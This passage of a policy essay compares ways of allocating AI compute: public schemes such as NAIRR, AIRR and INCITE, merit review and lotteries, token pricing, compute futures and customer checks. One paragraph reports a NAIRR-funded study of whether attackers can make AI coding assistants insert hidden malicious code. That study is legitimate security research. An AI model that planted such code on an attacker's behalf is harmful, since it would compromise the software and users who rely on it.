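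A NAIRR proposal is less than three pages long. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains who can use the resources and how proposals are reviewed. All users must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, but they need American citizenship for only a few of the machines. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They assess the team's experience, the feasibility of the work and whether the team needs the resources.

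A committee then matches the successful proposals to particular machines or services, and may grant less than the applicants requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants have 12 months to use their award, must report on progress, and must make their research products openly available. A team that only wants to test its program can submit a short form and get an answer within two weeks.

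NAIRR offers models as well as chips. Its January 2026 list of services included OpenAI and Anthropic, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) describes the offer as credits for using the companies' models. These credits presumably cover only what any customer can buy, and not unreleased models.

Companies that contribute to NAIRR also keep some influence over it. Every provider has a representative on the matching committee. A team that wants only government-funded machines can ask to keep its proposal hidden from the companies, which matters if the team is studying one of them. The companies can stop contributing. In January, the cloud services that Amazon, Google and Nvidia provide to NAIRR were all paused.

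The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, offers computing time through its AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with technical help. Under the routes it set up for companies in 2025, firms could get up to 5,000 GPU-hours almost on request and up to 50,000 after a quick check. Experts evaluated only larger requests.

Britain's Gateway route similarly gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours after a light review by one member of staff. UKRI makes these awards every two weeks and aims to give people access within a month of applying. It favours applicants who have never used AIRR, which partly offsets the advantage experienced teams have in the larger call.

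In July 2026 Britain also tried something close to a voucher. Its *Cloud access call* offered credits that winners can spend with an approved cloud company, and applicants could say which one they preferred. A government can expand such a scheme without building a computer, but it then depends on the companies' prices and spare capacity.

| Scheme | Who may apply | Usual award in GPU-hours | Who reviews | Time to access | Model included |
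|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Researchers in any country | 2–8 million on Frontier | Expert panels | 7½ months after the deadline | No |
| AIRR open access | UK organisations | 50,000–1.4 million | Other applicants | 38 days after the deadline, at the earliest | No |
| AIRR Gateway | UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | A staff member | About a month after applying | No |
| NAIRR research awards | US-based organisations | Varies by machine | Two or more reviewers | Up to about 3½ months after applying | Credits for commercial models |

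The Kenyan group could apply directly only to the first of these, whose awards are far too large for it. For the others, it would need a partner in Britain or the United States to lead the project. Researchers without a commercial model can run an open one on their allotted chips, and the best open models are months behind the leading ones.

### How much public compute there is

Running nonstop, Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, with its 100,000 or so chips, could supply that many in 20 days, and the 8 million hours of the British call in a little over three. Abilene would need two months to supply INCITE's 2026 hours on Frontier. These comparisons understate Abilene's advantage, because Frontier dates from 2022 and its chips are much weaker than new ones.

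The publicly funded computers that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR have about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and NAIRR shares some of those computers with other NSF programmes. The Abilene data centre alone had more than 70 times as many chips.

Academic researchers can do useful work without matching a company's computing power, and many projects need only one machine for a few weeks. But few universities can now build the largest models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. It also reports that the computing power used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows 20-fold in under two years. In January 2025 the British government promised to increase AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

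Public machines also have too little time for their current applicants. Australia's national scheme received 245 applications for 2026, requesting nearly three times the available time, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. NSF's award for ACCESS, its general scheme for computing time, ends in 2027, just as the permanent NAIRR is taking shape. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether the new arrangements will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers will know how to use them.

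### Who chooses the subjects

Merit review can rank tuberculosis projects against each other, but it is much less able to decide how much time tuberculosis should get compared with fusion energy, because each INCITE panel covers one scientific discipline. The managers on the awards committee have to divide the hours among disciplines. Under the published criteria they should favour impact, but the criteria include no method for comparing the impact of a cure with that of a power station.

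British governments have long said that experts should choose the projects while ministers set the overall budget and broad priorities. This is the Haldane principle, named after Richard Haldane, whose committee on the machinery of government reported in 1918. The historian David Edgerton has argued that the report contains no such principle and that later politicians attributed it to Haldane. The principle became law in the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which says that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must take it into account when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation.

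The principle stops ministers from deciding on individual proposals but lets them choose subjects. The 2026 British call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology, and proposals were scored partly on how well they fitted these subjects. A climate scientist could probably propose a project under AI for scientific discovery. Ministry staff also help make the final awards, so the ministry has more influence over individual proposals than the principle suggests.

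Priorities can also change without a public argument. The original NAIRR call, in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, included cancer treatment, farming and climate among its priority subjects. The list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 omits all three and concentrates on AI methods, automation, open-source tools and training. Projects on other subjects can still apply, but reviewers consider them second.

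The United States government sets the challenges for its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House (2025) gave the energy secretary 60 days to submit at least 20 challenges of national importance. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), published in February, lists challenges that include improving the electricity grid, digitising eight decades of nuclear research, and designing materials to order.

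In March the department invited teams to compete for $293 million by proposing work on these challenges, and in July it chose 278 projects. It used merit review only to choose among proposals that addressed the government's list. National laboratories belonging to the department and its nuclear security agency lead 87 of the projects, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department described the response as the largest to any of its funding calls, but the announcement did not give the number of teams that applied.

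Genesis gives winners supercomputer time and AI models from industry partners, both of which are scarce. Microsoft alone promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. In July the White House announced further challenges, covering the causes of chronic disease, the early detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger projects worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

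The list of permitted subjects can matter more than the reviewers' ranking. If the owner of the invented pool may consider only chronic disease, biological threats and national security, and the reviewers' scores stay the same, the virologists get their 20,000 hours, the drug company all 40,000 and the defence ministry the remaining 40,000. The security firm gets nothing, and neither does the Kenyan group, which has the highest score of the five.

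Officials can defend a list of problems on democratic grounds, because voters can punish them, but not a panel of professors, for leaving out a disease. A list also lets a government concentrate on problems that no single team would take on, such as the electricity grid. Experts choosing freely may favour the subjects that already have the most experts. However, a ministry is liable to choose problems that suit its own responsibilities, which may explain why the Department of Energy's first list leaned towards energy, physics and nuclear security. Voters also have little chance to object to an entry before the government funds it.

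LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, points out that an executive order can't create new funding or legal powers, so Genesis will need Congress to grow. Legislators could then debate the list when they vote on the money. They don't vote on how INCITE divides computing hours between biology and physics.

### How well reviewers choose

Merit review has a good claim to legitimacy only if reviewers can tell better proposals from worse ones. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from research grants, especially those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research.

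In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review process. They gave 25 real cancer-research applications to 43 reviewers in four panels and compared the scores reviewers gave before discussion. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications. An applicant's result therefore depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, nine of them only after revision, and reviewers may well agree more about proposals that are plainly bad.

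Danielle Li and Leila Agha found a much more encouraging result in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which compared review scores with research output for more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer related patents. These figures control for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers were apparently responding to something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

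Scores can predict results across 130,000 grants and still be of little use for choosing between two good proposals. In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the grants in Li and Agha's data that had scored in the best fifth, where most funding decisions now fall, and found that the scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive projects. The data also cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

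Computing awards may be easier to judge than NIH grants in one respect, because INCITE's staff can measure whether a protein simulation runs efficiently on Frontier, and two engineers should agree about that. But deciding whether the protein is worth simulating is as hard as any judgment NIH's reviewers make, and impact is the criterion that counts most.

Small differences in reviewers' scores can change how many hours each applicant receives. In the invented case, the security firm scored 7 and the drug company 6. If the true gap between the proposals is one point and individual reviewers' marks vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, also an invented figure, the drug company would score higher by chance about 15% of the time with five reviewers per proposal and about 25% of the time with two. It would then get 40,000 hours instead of 10,000, and the security firm would get none instead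 of 30,000.

### Lotteries among good proposals

Reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality, so in a partial lottery they approve the outstanding ones, reject the weak ones and leave the rest to a draw. In the invented case, the Kenyan group and the virologists might be in the top tier and the defence ministry in the bottom one, leaving the security firm and the drug company to draw for 40,000 hours. If the security firm wins, it gets 30,000 hours and the drug company gets 10,000. If the drug company wins, it gets all 40,000. On average, the security firm gets 15,000 hours and the drug company 25,000.

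The lottery loses little if the scores are accurate. Multiplying each applicant's hours by its merit score gives a total of 790,000 under the strict ranking and an average of 775,000 under the lottery, about 2% less. The lottery can improve decisions if the scores partly reflect noise or prejudice, because a reviewer who prefers familiar names can no longer tip a close decision. But one applicant would still lose out for reasons unrelated to its work, and a lottery between only two applicants can produce a very lopsided result.

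In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of awarding its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, by lottery. Assessors decide which applications are good enough to enter the draw. The academy reported that awards went to a more diverse group of researchers than in earlier years, though some of the change could have come from different people applying.

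Researchers have mixed feelings about lotteries. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants for unconventional ideas. In their 2020 results, 63% of 126 respondents accepted a lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Support was higher among people who had won, so the survey is weaker evidence that losers would accept the result.

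Applicants still have to write proposals for a lottery, but reviewers can avoid arguing over the ones ranked in the middle. Saving time matters more as AI speeds up research. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe peer review as one of science's ways of allocating resources and doubt that it can keep pace with AI systems that run their own research. They propose that people and AI agents trade for resources instead.

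That argument is strongest for mathematics and software, where an AI system could finish a project before a panel met. It is weaker for tuberculosis, because Tomašev and colleagues themselves expect physical tests to remain the bottleneck, and a 38-day wait for GPU-hours adds little to years of drug trials. A four-month review might still matter to a doctoral student, since it takes up about a tenth of a three-year degree.

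### Dual-use proposals

Public bodies judge a research plan once, before the work starts, whereas a laboratory can filter every request its model receives. Several people share the job of checking for danger, and none of them sees the whole project.

Applicants have to declare the sensitive parts of their projects themselves. INCITE asks them to identify any software or data under export control and give its official classification number. The computing centre then works out how to protect it. NAIRR applicants list restrictions on their code and data, and for some federal facilities they also give their team members' citizenship. INCITE tells applicants to leave citizenship out of the biographical sketches that reviewers read. These rules mainly protect information from theft and would not necessarily identify a team whose own results were dangerous.

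A university's export control office decides whether the work needs a licence, and American law generally exempts research results that the team intends to publish. In biology, an institutional biosafety committee, which includes members from outside the university, reviews experiments with engineered genetic material. The committee usually does not review work done entirely on a computer. A federal policy of May 2024 on dangerous biological research only encouraged universities to oversee such computing work, and a year later Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

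Expert review protects against misuse less than one might expect. None of the six criteria that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR research concerns misuse, and INCITE's criteria cover merit, method, the team and the resources. Britain asks reviewers to score how an applicant manages ethical risks, and UKRI expects projects to check their foreign partners. But UKRI warns reviewers that they may get proposals from outside their discipline, so a fusion physicist could have to judge a virologist's plan for keeping a dangerous result secret.

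Some research that would trigger an AI company's filters gets public support. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR computers to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code into otherwise normal programs. On a public computer running an open model, no company's filters would interrupt the experiment. If the team used NAIRR credits for a commercial model, it would presumably still face the company's filters.

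LawAI sees Genesis as a chance for the federal government to improve its own ability to oversee AI-enabled science, especially in biotechnology. Better oversight would help most with projects that change after approval. A team that promised to forecast influenza strains might start designing them, and the supercomputer's operator would see only that a program was using processors. INCITE's annual check for changes of scope might catch the shift, but a NAIRR award lasts at most 12 months and could end before an annual check took place.

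The virologists in the invented case could face a problem even if they did exactly what they proposed. NAIRR requires teams to make their research products openly available, so that the public benefits from what it paid for. If their product were a model that predicts which mutations help influenza spread, anybody could download it. An institution might ask to hold the model back, but NAIRR's published criteria include no guidance for reviewers on how to weigh that request against the openness rule.

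## How prices allocate compute and access

A research team that wants computing time from INCITE writes up to 15 pages about its plans, while a team that rents chips from a cloud company mostly needs a way to pay. Most outsiders who use a frontier model or an AI chip pay for it, and the terms of sale affect which problems get worked on even when the seller never learns what they are.

### What buyers pay for

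Developers who build a model into their own software usually pay by the token, a fragment of text that is three or four characters long in English. Sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In February 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, then its strongest public model. At those rates, a thousand-word summary of a 100,000-word book cost about 70 cents.

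The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of a model achieving the same benchmark score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to six cents three years later. Frontier models haven't become cheap in the same way, so a group whose problem needs one still has to budget for it.

Ordinary users pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing, and have a limit on use. Some sellers also charge more for faster responses. In 2025 OpenAI charged double its standard rate for priority handling of GPT-5 requests and half for requests that could wait. Anthropic sold a faster version of Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price.

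Large buyers reserve chips by contract, often for years, and keep them whether or not they use them. Smaller buyers can reserve chips too. Amazon sells blocks of chips for set dates, and it raised the price by about 15% in January 2026, to roughly $5.20 an hour for an Nvidia H200. Everyone else rents by the hour if the provider has chips free. Published rates for the older H100 ran from $1.79 to $10 an hour across 13 providers in 2025, according to *Trading AI Compute*, a brief from the investment firm Social Capital.

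| Way of paying | Example price | Who comes first when supply is short |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | $5 and $25 per million (Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Customers still within their rate limits |
| Subscription | $20 to $200 a month | Higher plans, up to a cap |
| Paid priority | Twice the standard rate (GPT-5, 2025) | Whoever pays the premium |
| Reserved chips | About $5.20 per H200-hour (Amazon, January 2026) | The holder of the reservation, even if the chips sit idle |
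| Hourly rental | $1.79 to $10 per H100-hour (2025) | Whoever asks first |

These are list prices, which big customers rarely pay. *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, from the consultancy BCG, explains that laboratories and other large users negotiate discounts privately and that nobody reports them. A university paying list price therefore can't tell how much more it pays than OpenAI.

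Chip rents change quickly. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February. A group that wrote a grant application in January could have found in summer that its money bought half as many hours as planned. By late 2026, The Information was reporting that rates were falling.

### Limits and queues instead of higher prices

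Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity. AI companies in that position often tighten usage limits or make people wait, rather than raising prices until demand falls to match capacity, as a standard economic model would predict.

Flat fees are part of the reason AI companies limit usage. At Opus 4.6's rate, $20 buys 800,000 tokens of output, and a subscriber who leaves a coding agent running can use far more than that. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Raising the fee for everyone would have made the other subscribers pay for this heavy use.

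Sellers also treat customers as an investment. A developer who chooses a model builds software around it, and a student who learns on one may bring it to an employer. Sudden price rises drive away people with small budgets, some of whom will have large ones later. Such rises also make people angry. In a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to charge more for snow shovels after a snowstorm.

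Under a usage cap, a student with $20 can use the system as much as a banker on the same plan, whereas in an auction the banker could outbid the student. The cap doesn't depend on the value of the work, so a subscriber checking a proof and one writing limericks hit the same limit, and either can get around it by paying for a second account. A queue makes people wait, which is a much bigger problem for a doctor with a patient in the room than for someone whose program can retry overnight. Neither arrangement is any use for a problem that needs 40,000 GPU-hours, so the group working on it has to buy the compute or go without.

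### Auctioning the invented pool

Suppose the owner of the 100,000 hours holds a single-price auction. Each applicant states how many hours it wants and the most it will pay per hour. The owner accepts the highest bids until the hours run out, and every winner pays the lowest accepted bid for each hour.

| Applicant | Bid | Hours | Bid after the grant | Hours after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
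| A. Drug company | $8 | 40,000 | $8 | 40,000 |
| B. Kenyan university group | $1 | 0 | $6 | 40,000 |
| C. Security firm | $5 | 30,000 | $5 | 20,000 |
| D. Virology laboratory | $2 | 0 | $2 | 0 |
| E. Defence ministry | $3 | 30,000 | $3 | 0 |
| Price everyone pays | | $3 | | $5 |

In the first round the ministry gets 30,000 of the 50,000 hours it wanted, and its bid sets the price. The two applicants with the best merit scores get nothing.

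Suppose a foundation gives the Kenyan group enough money to bid $6 an hour. The group gets all 40,000 hours it wants, the security firm drops to 20,000, the ministry gets none, and the price rises to $5. The group pays $200,000. The drug company's bill rises from $120,000 to $200,000 although its project hasn't changed, and the owner's revenue rises from $300,000 to $500,000. When the supply of chips is fixed, much of the benefit of a grant goes to whoever owns them.

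A smaller grant would have bought more hours per dollar. With a bid of $4, the group would have got 30,000 hours for $120,000. The last 10,000 hours cost it another $80,000 and, though the foundation had no reason to notice, were taken from the search for flaws in hospital software.

Bidders can also gain by asking for less, whereas under proportional cuts the ministry gained by exaggerating its request. If the ministry requests 29,000 hours in the first round instead of 50,000, the top three bids total 99,000 hours, the virologists get the last 1,000, and the price falls to $2 an hour. The ministry gives up 1,000 hours and pays $58,000 instead of $90,000. It would have to guess the other bids well, but a large buyer that takes part in every round could learn to do that.

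### Why anyone would want this

The classic defence of prices is Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. It argues that the knowledge needed to allocate resources well is scattered among people who could never report all of it to a planner, and that prices let each of them act on their own part. If the security firm discovers that a small, cheap model finds nearly as many flaws, it drops out of the bidding without having to tell anybody what it learned, and the hours go to someone else. A review panel would learn this only by asking the right question, probably after it had made the award.

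An auction takes an afternoon, while INCITE's applicants wait seven and a half months. It needs no reviewers, so their inconsistency and prejudice don't affect the result. A drug company can keep its research plans from rivals who might sit on a review panel, and a group working on something unpopular or embarrassing doesn't have to win over a committee of its peers.

Prices settle competing priorities without debate. The ministry gets the compute because it offers $3 and the virologists offer $2, and nobody has to say that intelligence matters more than influenza. Some people will find that a relief, while others will think that an identifiable person should make such a choice.

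Another argument for allocating compute by price is that high rents give investors a reason to build more data centres, whereas a merit panel can only divide the hours it has. New supply arrives slowly, though, and anyone who borrows to build a data centre has to guess what an hour of compute will rent for when it opens.

### Exchanges and futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. In May 2026, CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, announced futures contracts on chip rental. Each is meant to represent one month of renting a GPU, and its value would follow indexes of hourly rents for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026).

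Suppose a start-up expects to rent 100 chips for a month next summer, about 73,000 chip-hours, and buys futures at $3 per chip-hour. If the index rises to $4, its rent goes up by $73,000 and its futures gain $73,000. If the index falls to $2, it saves $73,000 on rent and loses the same amount on the futures. Either way it pays a net $219,000, so it can plan. A data centre owner would sell such futures to guarantee its income, and could show the contract to a bank.

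The hedge pays out money but doesn't secure any chips, so if every provider is full next summer, the start-up will have a profit from the hedge and nowhere to run its program. The hedge also works only as well as the start-up's own rent tracks the index, and it may track it badly, since rents for the same chip range from $1.79 to $10.

Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) supports its case with precedents, arguing that crude oil futures brought money into drilling after about 1983 and that radio spectrum auctions did something similar in the 1990s. Kelly Littlepage, head of OneChronos, which is building its own compute market, thinks the comparison with commodities fails. Compute is "not fungible. It's not storable. It's not transportable", Littlepage told Axios in *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026).

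Storage is the weaker part of that objection, because electricity is also hard to store and people have traded electricity futures for decades. The lack of fungibility is a harder problem, because one hour of compute isn't always as good as another. Social Capital cites a study that found performance gaps of up to 34.5% between chips that should be the same. At that gap, if both chips rent for $3 an hour, the slower one needs about $4.60 of rent to do what the faster one does for $3.

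OneChronos wants to use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages, and is working with Paul Milgrom, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for work on auctions. The virologists' forecast is worthless unless it finishes, and in an ordinary auction they might pay for 1,000 useless hours, as in the round above. In a combinatorial auction they could bid for 20,000 hours on linked chips in one particular month, and pay nothing if they don't get the whole package. The auctioneer then looks for the set of compatible bids with the highest total value. This would give some problems a fairer chance at compute, but only if the people bidding for them can pay.

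By early December 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, had not approved CME's compute futures. It asked for public comments in the summer. Its chairman, Michael Selig, supports the idea and said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute", Markets Media reported. CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. In November the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, which delays the first trades until early 2027 at the earliest, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Financial Times*. Smaller exchanges were also still waiting for approval.

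CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, has complained about the delay because Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, already offers something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi announced its compute contracts in July (Fortune, 2026).

Officials worry that compute rents are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them. As an invented example, suppose a provider rents out a million hours a month and holds futures on ten million. Holding back 100,000 hours would lose it $300,000 in rent at $3 an hour, but if that raised the price index by ten cents, its futures would gain $1 million. The law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) lists the CFTC's questions, including whether any existing price series is reliable enough to settle a contract. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute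 help or harm AI economy* describes the further danger that futures could spread losses from a heavily indebted AI industry to the rest of finance.

### What bids leave out

A bid depends on both how much an applicant wants the hours and how much money it has. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries, while obesity drugs sell very well in rich ones. If the two groups of patients swapped incomes, the bids in the invented case would probably swap too, even if the science stayed the same.

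Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why even rich bidders would spend too little on research. Research is risky, and firms can't insure against failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. A discovery costs the same to make however many people use it, so society gains most when it is free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it. Discoverers can also rarely stop others from using what they find. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results feed into other people's inventions.

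Arrow also noticed that buyers of information don't know what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it.

Governments respond with patents and grants, and companies sometimes pay for basic research. OpenAI paid for thousands of attempts at open problems in mathematics and gave the results away. In return it got publicity and a way to test its model. This fits Arrow's account, since the company did research that it could benefit from in some other form.

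Cheap compute would not by itself correct the neglect of tuberculosis. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, including the cost of capital and of failures. The Kenyan group's $200,000 of computing is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. A promising compound would still need a company willing to pay for trials, and that company would be weighing the same patients' incomes. Tomašev and colleagues want people to deliberately design markets for AI-run science to serve the public good, and they accept that some outcomes cannot be compared on a common scale.

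Arrow's argument would hold even with many sellers, but compute has few. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. A dominant owner can earn more by selling less. If the owner of the hypothetical pool offers only 70,000 hours, the drug company and the security firm buy them all at $5, and revenue rises from $300,000 to $350,000. The ministry gets nothing, and the owner keeps 30,000 hours, which it could use for its own research if it were a laboratory. If ten owners held 10,000 hours each, one that held back its share would lose $30,000, because the price would stay at $3.

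### Testing "Photons = Tokens"

Litowitz and colleagues, an investor and two academics, estimate how many tokens AI systems could produce by dividing a high projection of American AI electricity use in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours, by 0.0005 watt-hours per token. That gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year. At 100 tokens per question, each of eight billion people could ask about 2,200 questions a day. They argue that because this supply is finite, someone decides who gets to use it, and the candidates are markets, governments and platforms (the companies that run the models).

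The 2,200 figure is uncertain. The paper's range for energy per token runs from a fifth of its main estimate to four times it, so the figure could be anywhere from 550 to 11,000. The figure also counts electricity that will go to training, whose share the paper puts at 30–40%. At a thousand tokens a question, which the paper treats as a substantial exchange, the budget drops to 225 questions.

Hardly anyone has even 225 questions a day, so on the paper's own figures there is probably enough compute for both of the uses it contrasts, a doctor's diagnostic query and a teenager's throwaway video. Compute is scarcer for long jobs. If an AI agent needs ten million tokens for a serious piece of research (an illustrative figure), the same budget allows each person one such job every 44 days. This calculation holds chip efficiency at its 2024 level, and the budget would allow more if chips became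 more efficient. The scarcity argument therefore applies to research and to the strongest models, and much less to everyday questions.

Litowitz and colleagues follow Arrow in arguing that markets favour questions that earn money for the person asking them. A question about antibiotic resistance is worth a great deal to society but earns the questioner nothing, while one about advertising clicks pays at once. Litowitz and colleagues also claim that markets are structurally biased towards uses whose value is known in advance. The industry's own spending is evidence against this. By outside estimates, OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025, when nobody knew what that would yield. Investors accept uncertainty when they expect to own the result. The bias is against work whose benefits go to other people. A cure for a disease common in rich countries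 can be as uncertain as one for tuberculosis and still attract funding.

An AI answer to a single hard question can't be priced efficiently, because users can't compare answers they don't yet have. This is less of a problem for people who use models every day, since they learn which ones are reliable and can try the same question on two models for a few cents. The seller charges by the token, so it gets paid even if the answer is useless. The buyer therefore bears the risk in Arrow's problem, which is that buyers can't judge the value of information before they have it. That risk is greatest for research questions, where the buyer may need months to find out whether the answer was right.

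The March 2026 paper is right that companies allocate compute and access through price tiers, rate limits and usage rules, and answer mainly to shareholders. Since June, however, the US government has intervened in those decisions several times. Anyone who can rent chips can also run an open model without accepting a laboratory's terms.

Litowitz and colleagues propose utility-style regulation for chips, competition policy for tokens, and some public allocation for questions with high social value. They cite the telephone network, which had to serve all customers on equal terms. That precedent is a problem for dual-use requests, because a laboratory under the same duty could not refuse to write an exploit for a customer who paid the standard rate. Lawmakers would have to write exceptions, and whoever applied them would again be choosing among requests.

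The public-funding proposal fits the evidence better, and it works within the market. In the invented auction, a grant was enough to put tuberculosis second in line. The grant's drawbacks were the cost to others and the windfall to the owner, both of which shrink if governments also pay for new supply.

The paper ends with the question of how much capacity the present generation should leave for later ones. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit fifty years away counts for less than a tenth as much as the same benefit today. The question makes sense for copper, which can be left in the ground for later use, but GPU-hours can't be saved, and a cure found with them today would still work in 2075.

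### Selling to people who might do harm

An auctioneer who sees only bids can't distinguish a security firm from a ransomware gang, and the gang may bid more if it expects a larger profit. The price also leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller sells 30,000 hours of compute at $5 an hour, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the buyer is an attacker who will do $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, or about $1.67 an hour. Only a seller that had to pay for the damage would have this reason to add that amount to the price or spend up to that much finding out who the buyer is.

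In practice, controlling access depends on customer checks, often called "know your customer" after the rules for banks. Cloud companies already verify payment details, partly because criminals use stolen cards to run up bills, and American ones screen for people under sanctions. Since November the American companies have also had to consider whether a large customer is Chinese. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making them verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large, potentially dangerous models. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for checks only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most customers the paperwork.

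A threshold set for frontier training would not cover the security firm or the gang. Thirty thousand hours on an H100 comes to roughly 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a training run. Someone using an open model to look for security flaws needs even less compute, and no laboratory's filter would screen their requests.

Sellers who check their customers carefully also lose business to sellers who don't. Resellers make the problem worse, because a provider that has vetted its own customer knows little about whoever rents from that customer. The CFTC has asked about know-your-customer problems specific to compute. These barely arise with cash-settled futures, because no chips change hands, but they become serious with contracts that end in delivery. Such a contract could pass through several traders, and the exchange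 would have to check the last one before handing over the machines. At least one start-up, Compute Desk, is building technology for these contracts (Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

The virologists' case shows the opposite fault. Their work is sensitive, so a careful seller might want to know a good deal about them, but nobody in the auction asks because their $2 bid lost.

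### Taking a complaint somewhere

An applicant that is outbid has little basis for complaining to the seller, because others offered more. Its realistic option is to seek money from a funder, such as a foundation or a research council, where it faces the same reviewers and delays that the auction avoided.

Buyers who suspect sellers of colluding or holding back supply can complain to a competition authority. American law punishes rivals who agree on prices or on holding back supply, but a company that became dominant lawfully may charge what it likes. The owner who kept back 30,000 hours would probably not be breaking the law. European law is somewhat stricter because a dominant firm's excessive prices can count as an abuse, though regulators rarely win such cases.

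The CFTC's consultation is one of the few places where the public can object to how a compute market will work before it opens. It had drawn more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). But the consultation concerns trading rules, so a comment that tuberculosis researchers can't afford the chips would be outside its scope.

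If someone buys access to an AI system and uses it in an attack, the victims can sue the attacker, if anyone finds the attacker, and perhaps the seller, if a law like the draft SAFE AI Act makes developers liable. People harmed because nobody bought compute to work on their problem, such as a patient in Kisumu who needs a drug that nobody looked for, have no one to sue. They can only hope that a legislature changes who has the money to bid for compute, by funding research or, as some have proposed, by giving everyone an equal entitlement to compute that they could use or sell.

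## What makes an allocation legitimate

In the invented case, a merit panel gives the Kenyan tuberculosis group all 40,000 hours it wants, an auction gives it none, and an order like the one of June 2026 bars it. Somebody loses under every rule. An allocation is legitimate if the losers have reason to accept it, and philosophers have mostly looked for that reason in the consent of the people affected, the results of the decision or the fairness of the procedure.

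Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean people's actual acceptance of a decision-maker's authority, which can be measured. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes this approach and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis if the public didn't think its owners had the right to run it. But people can accept or reject an authority without good reason. A company might win acceptance by advertising, and a careful public body might face undeserved distrust.

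### Consent

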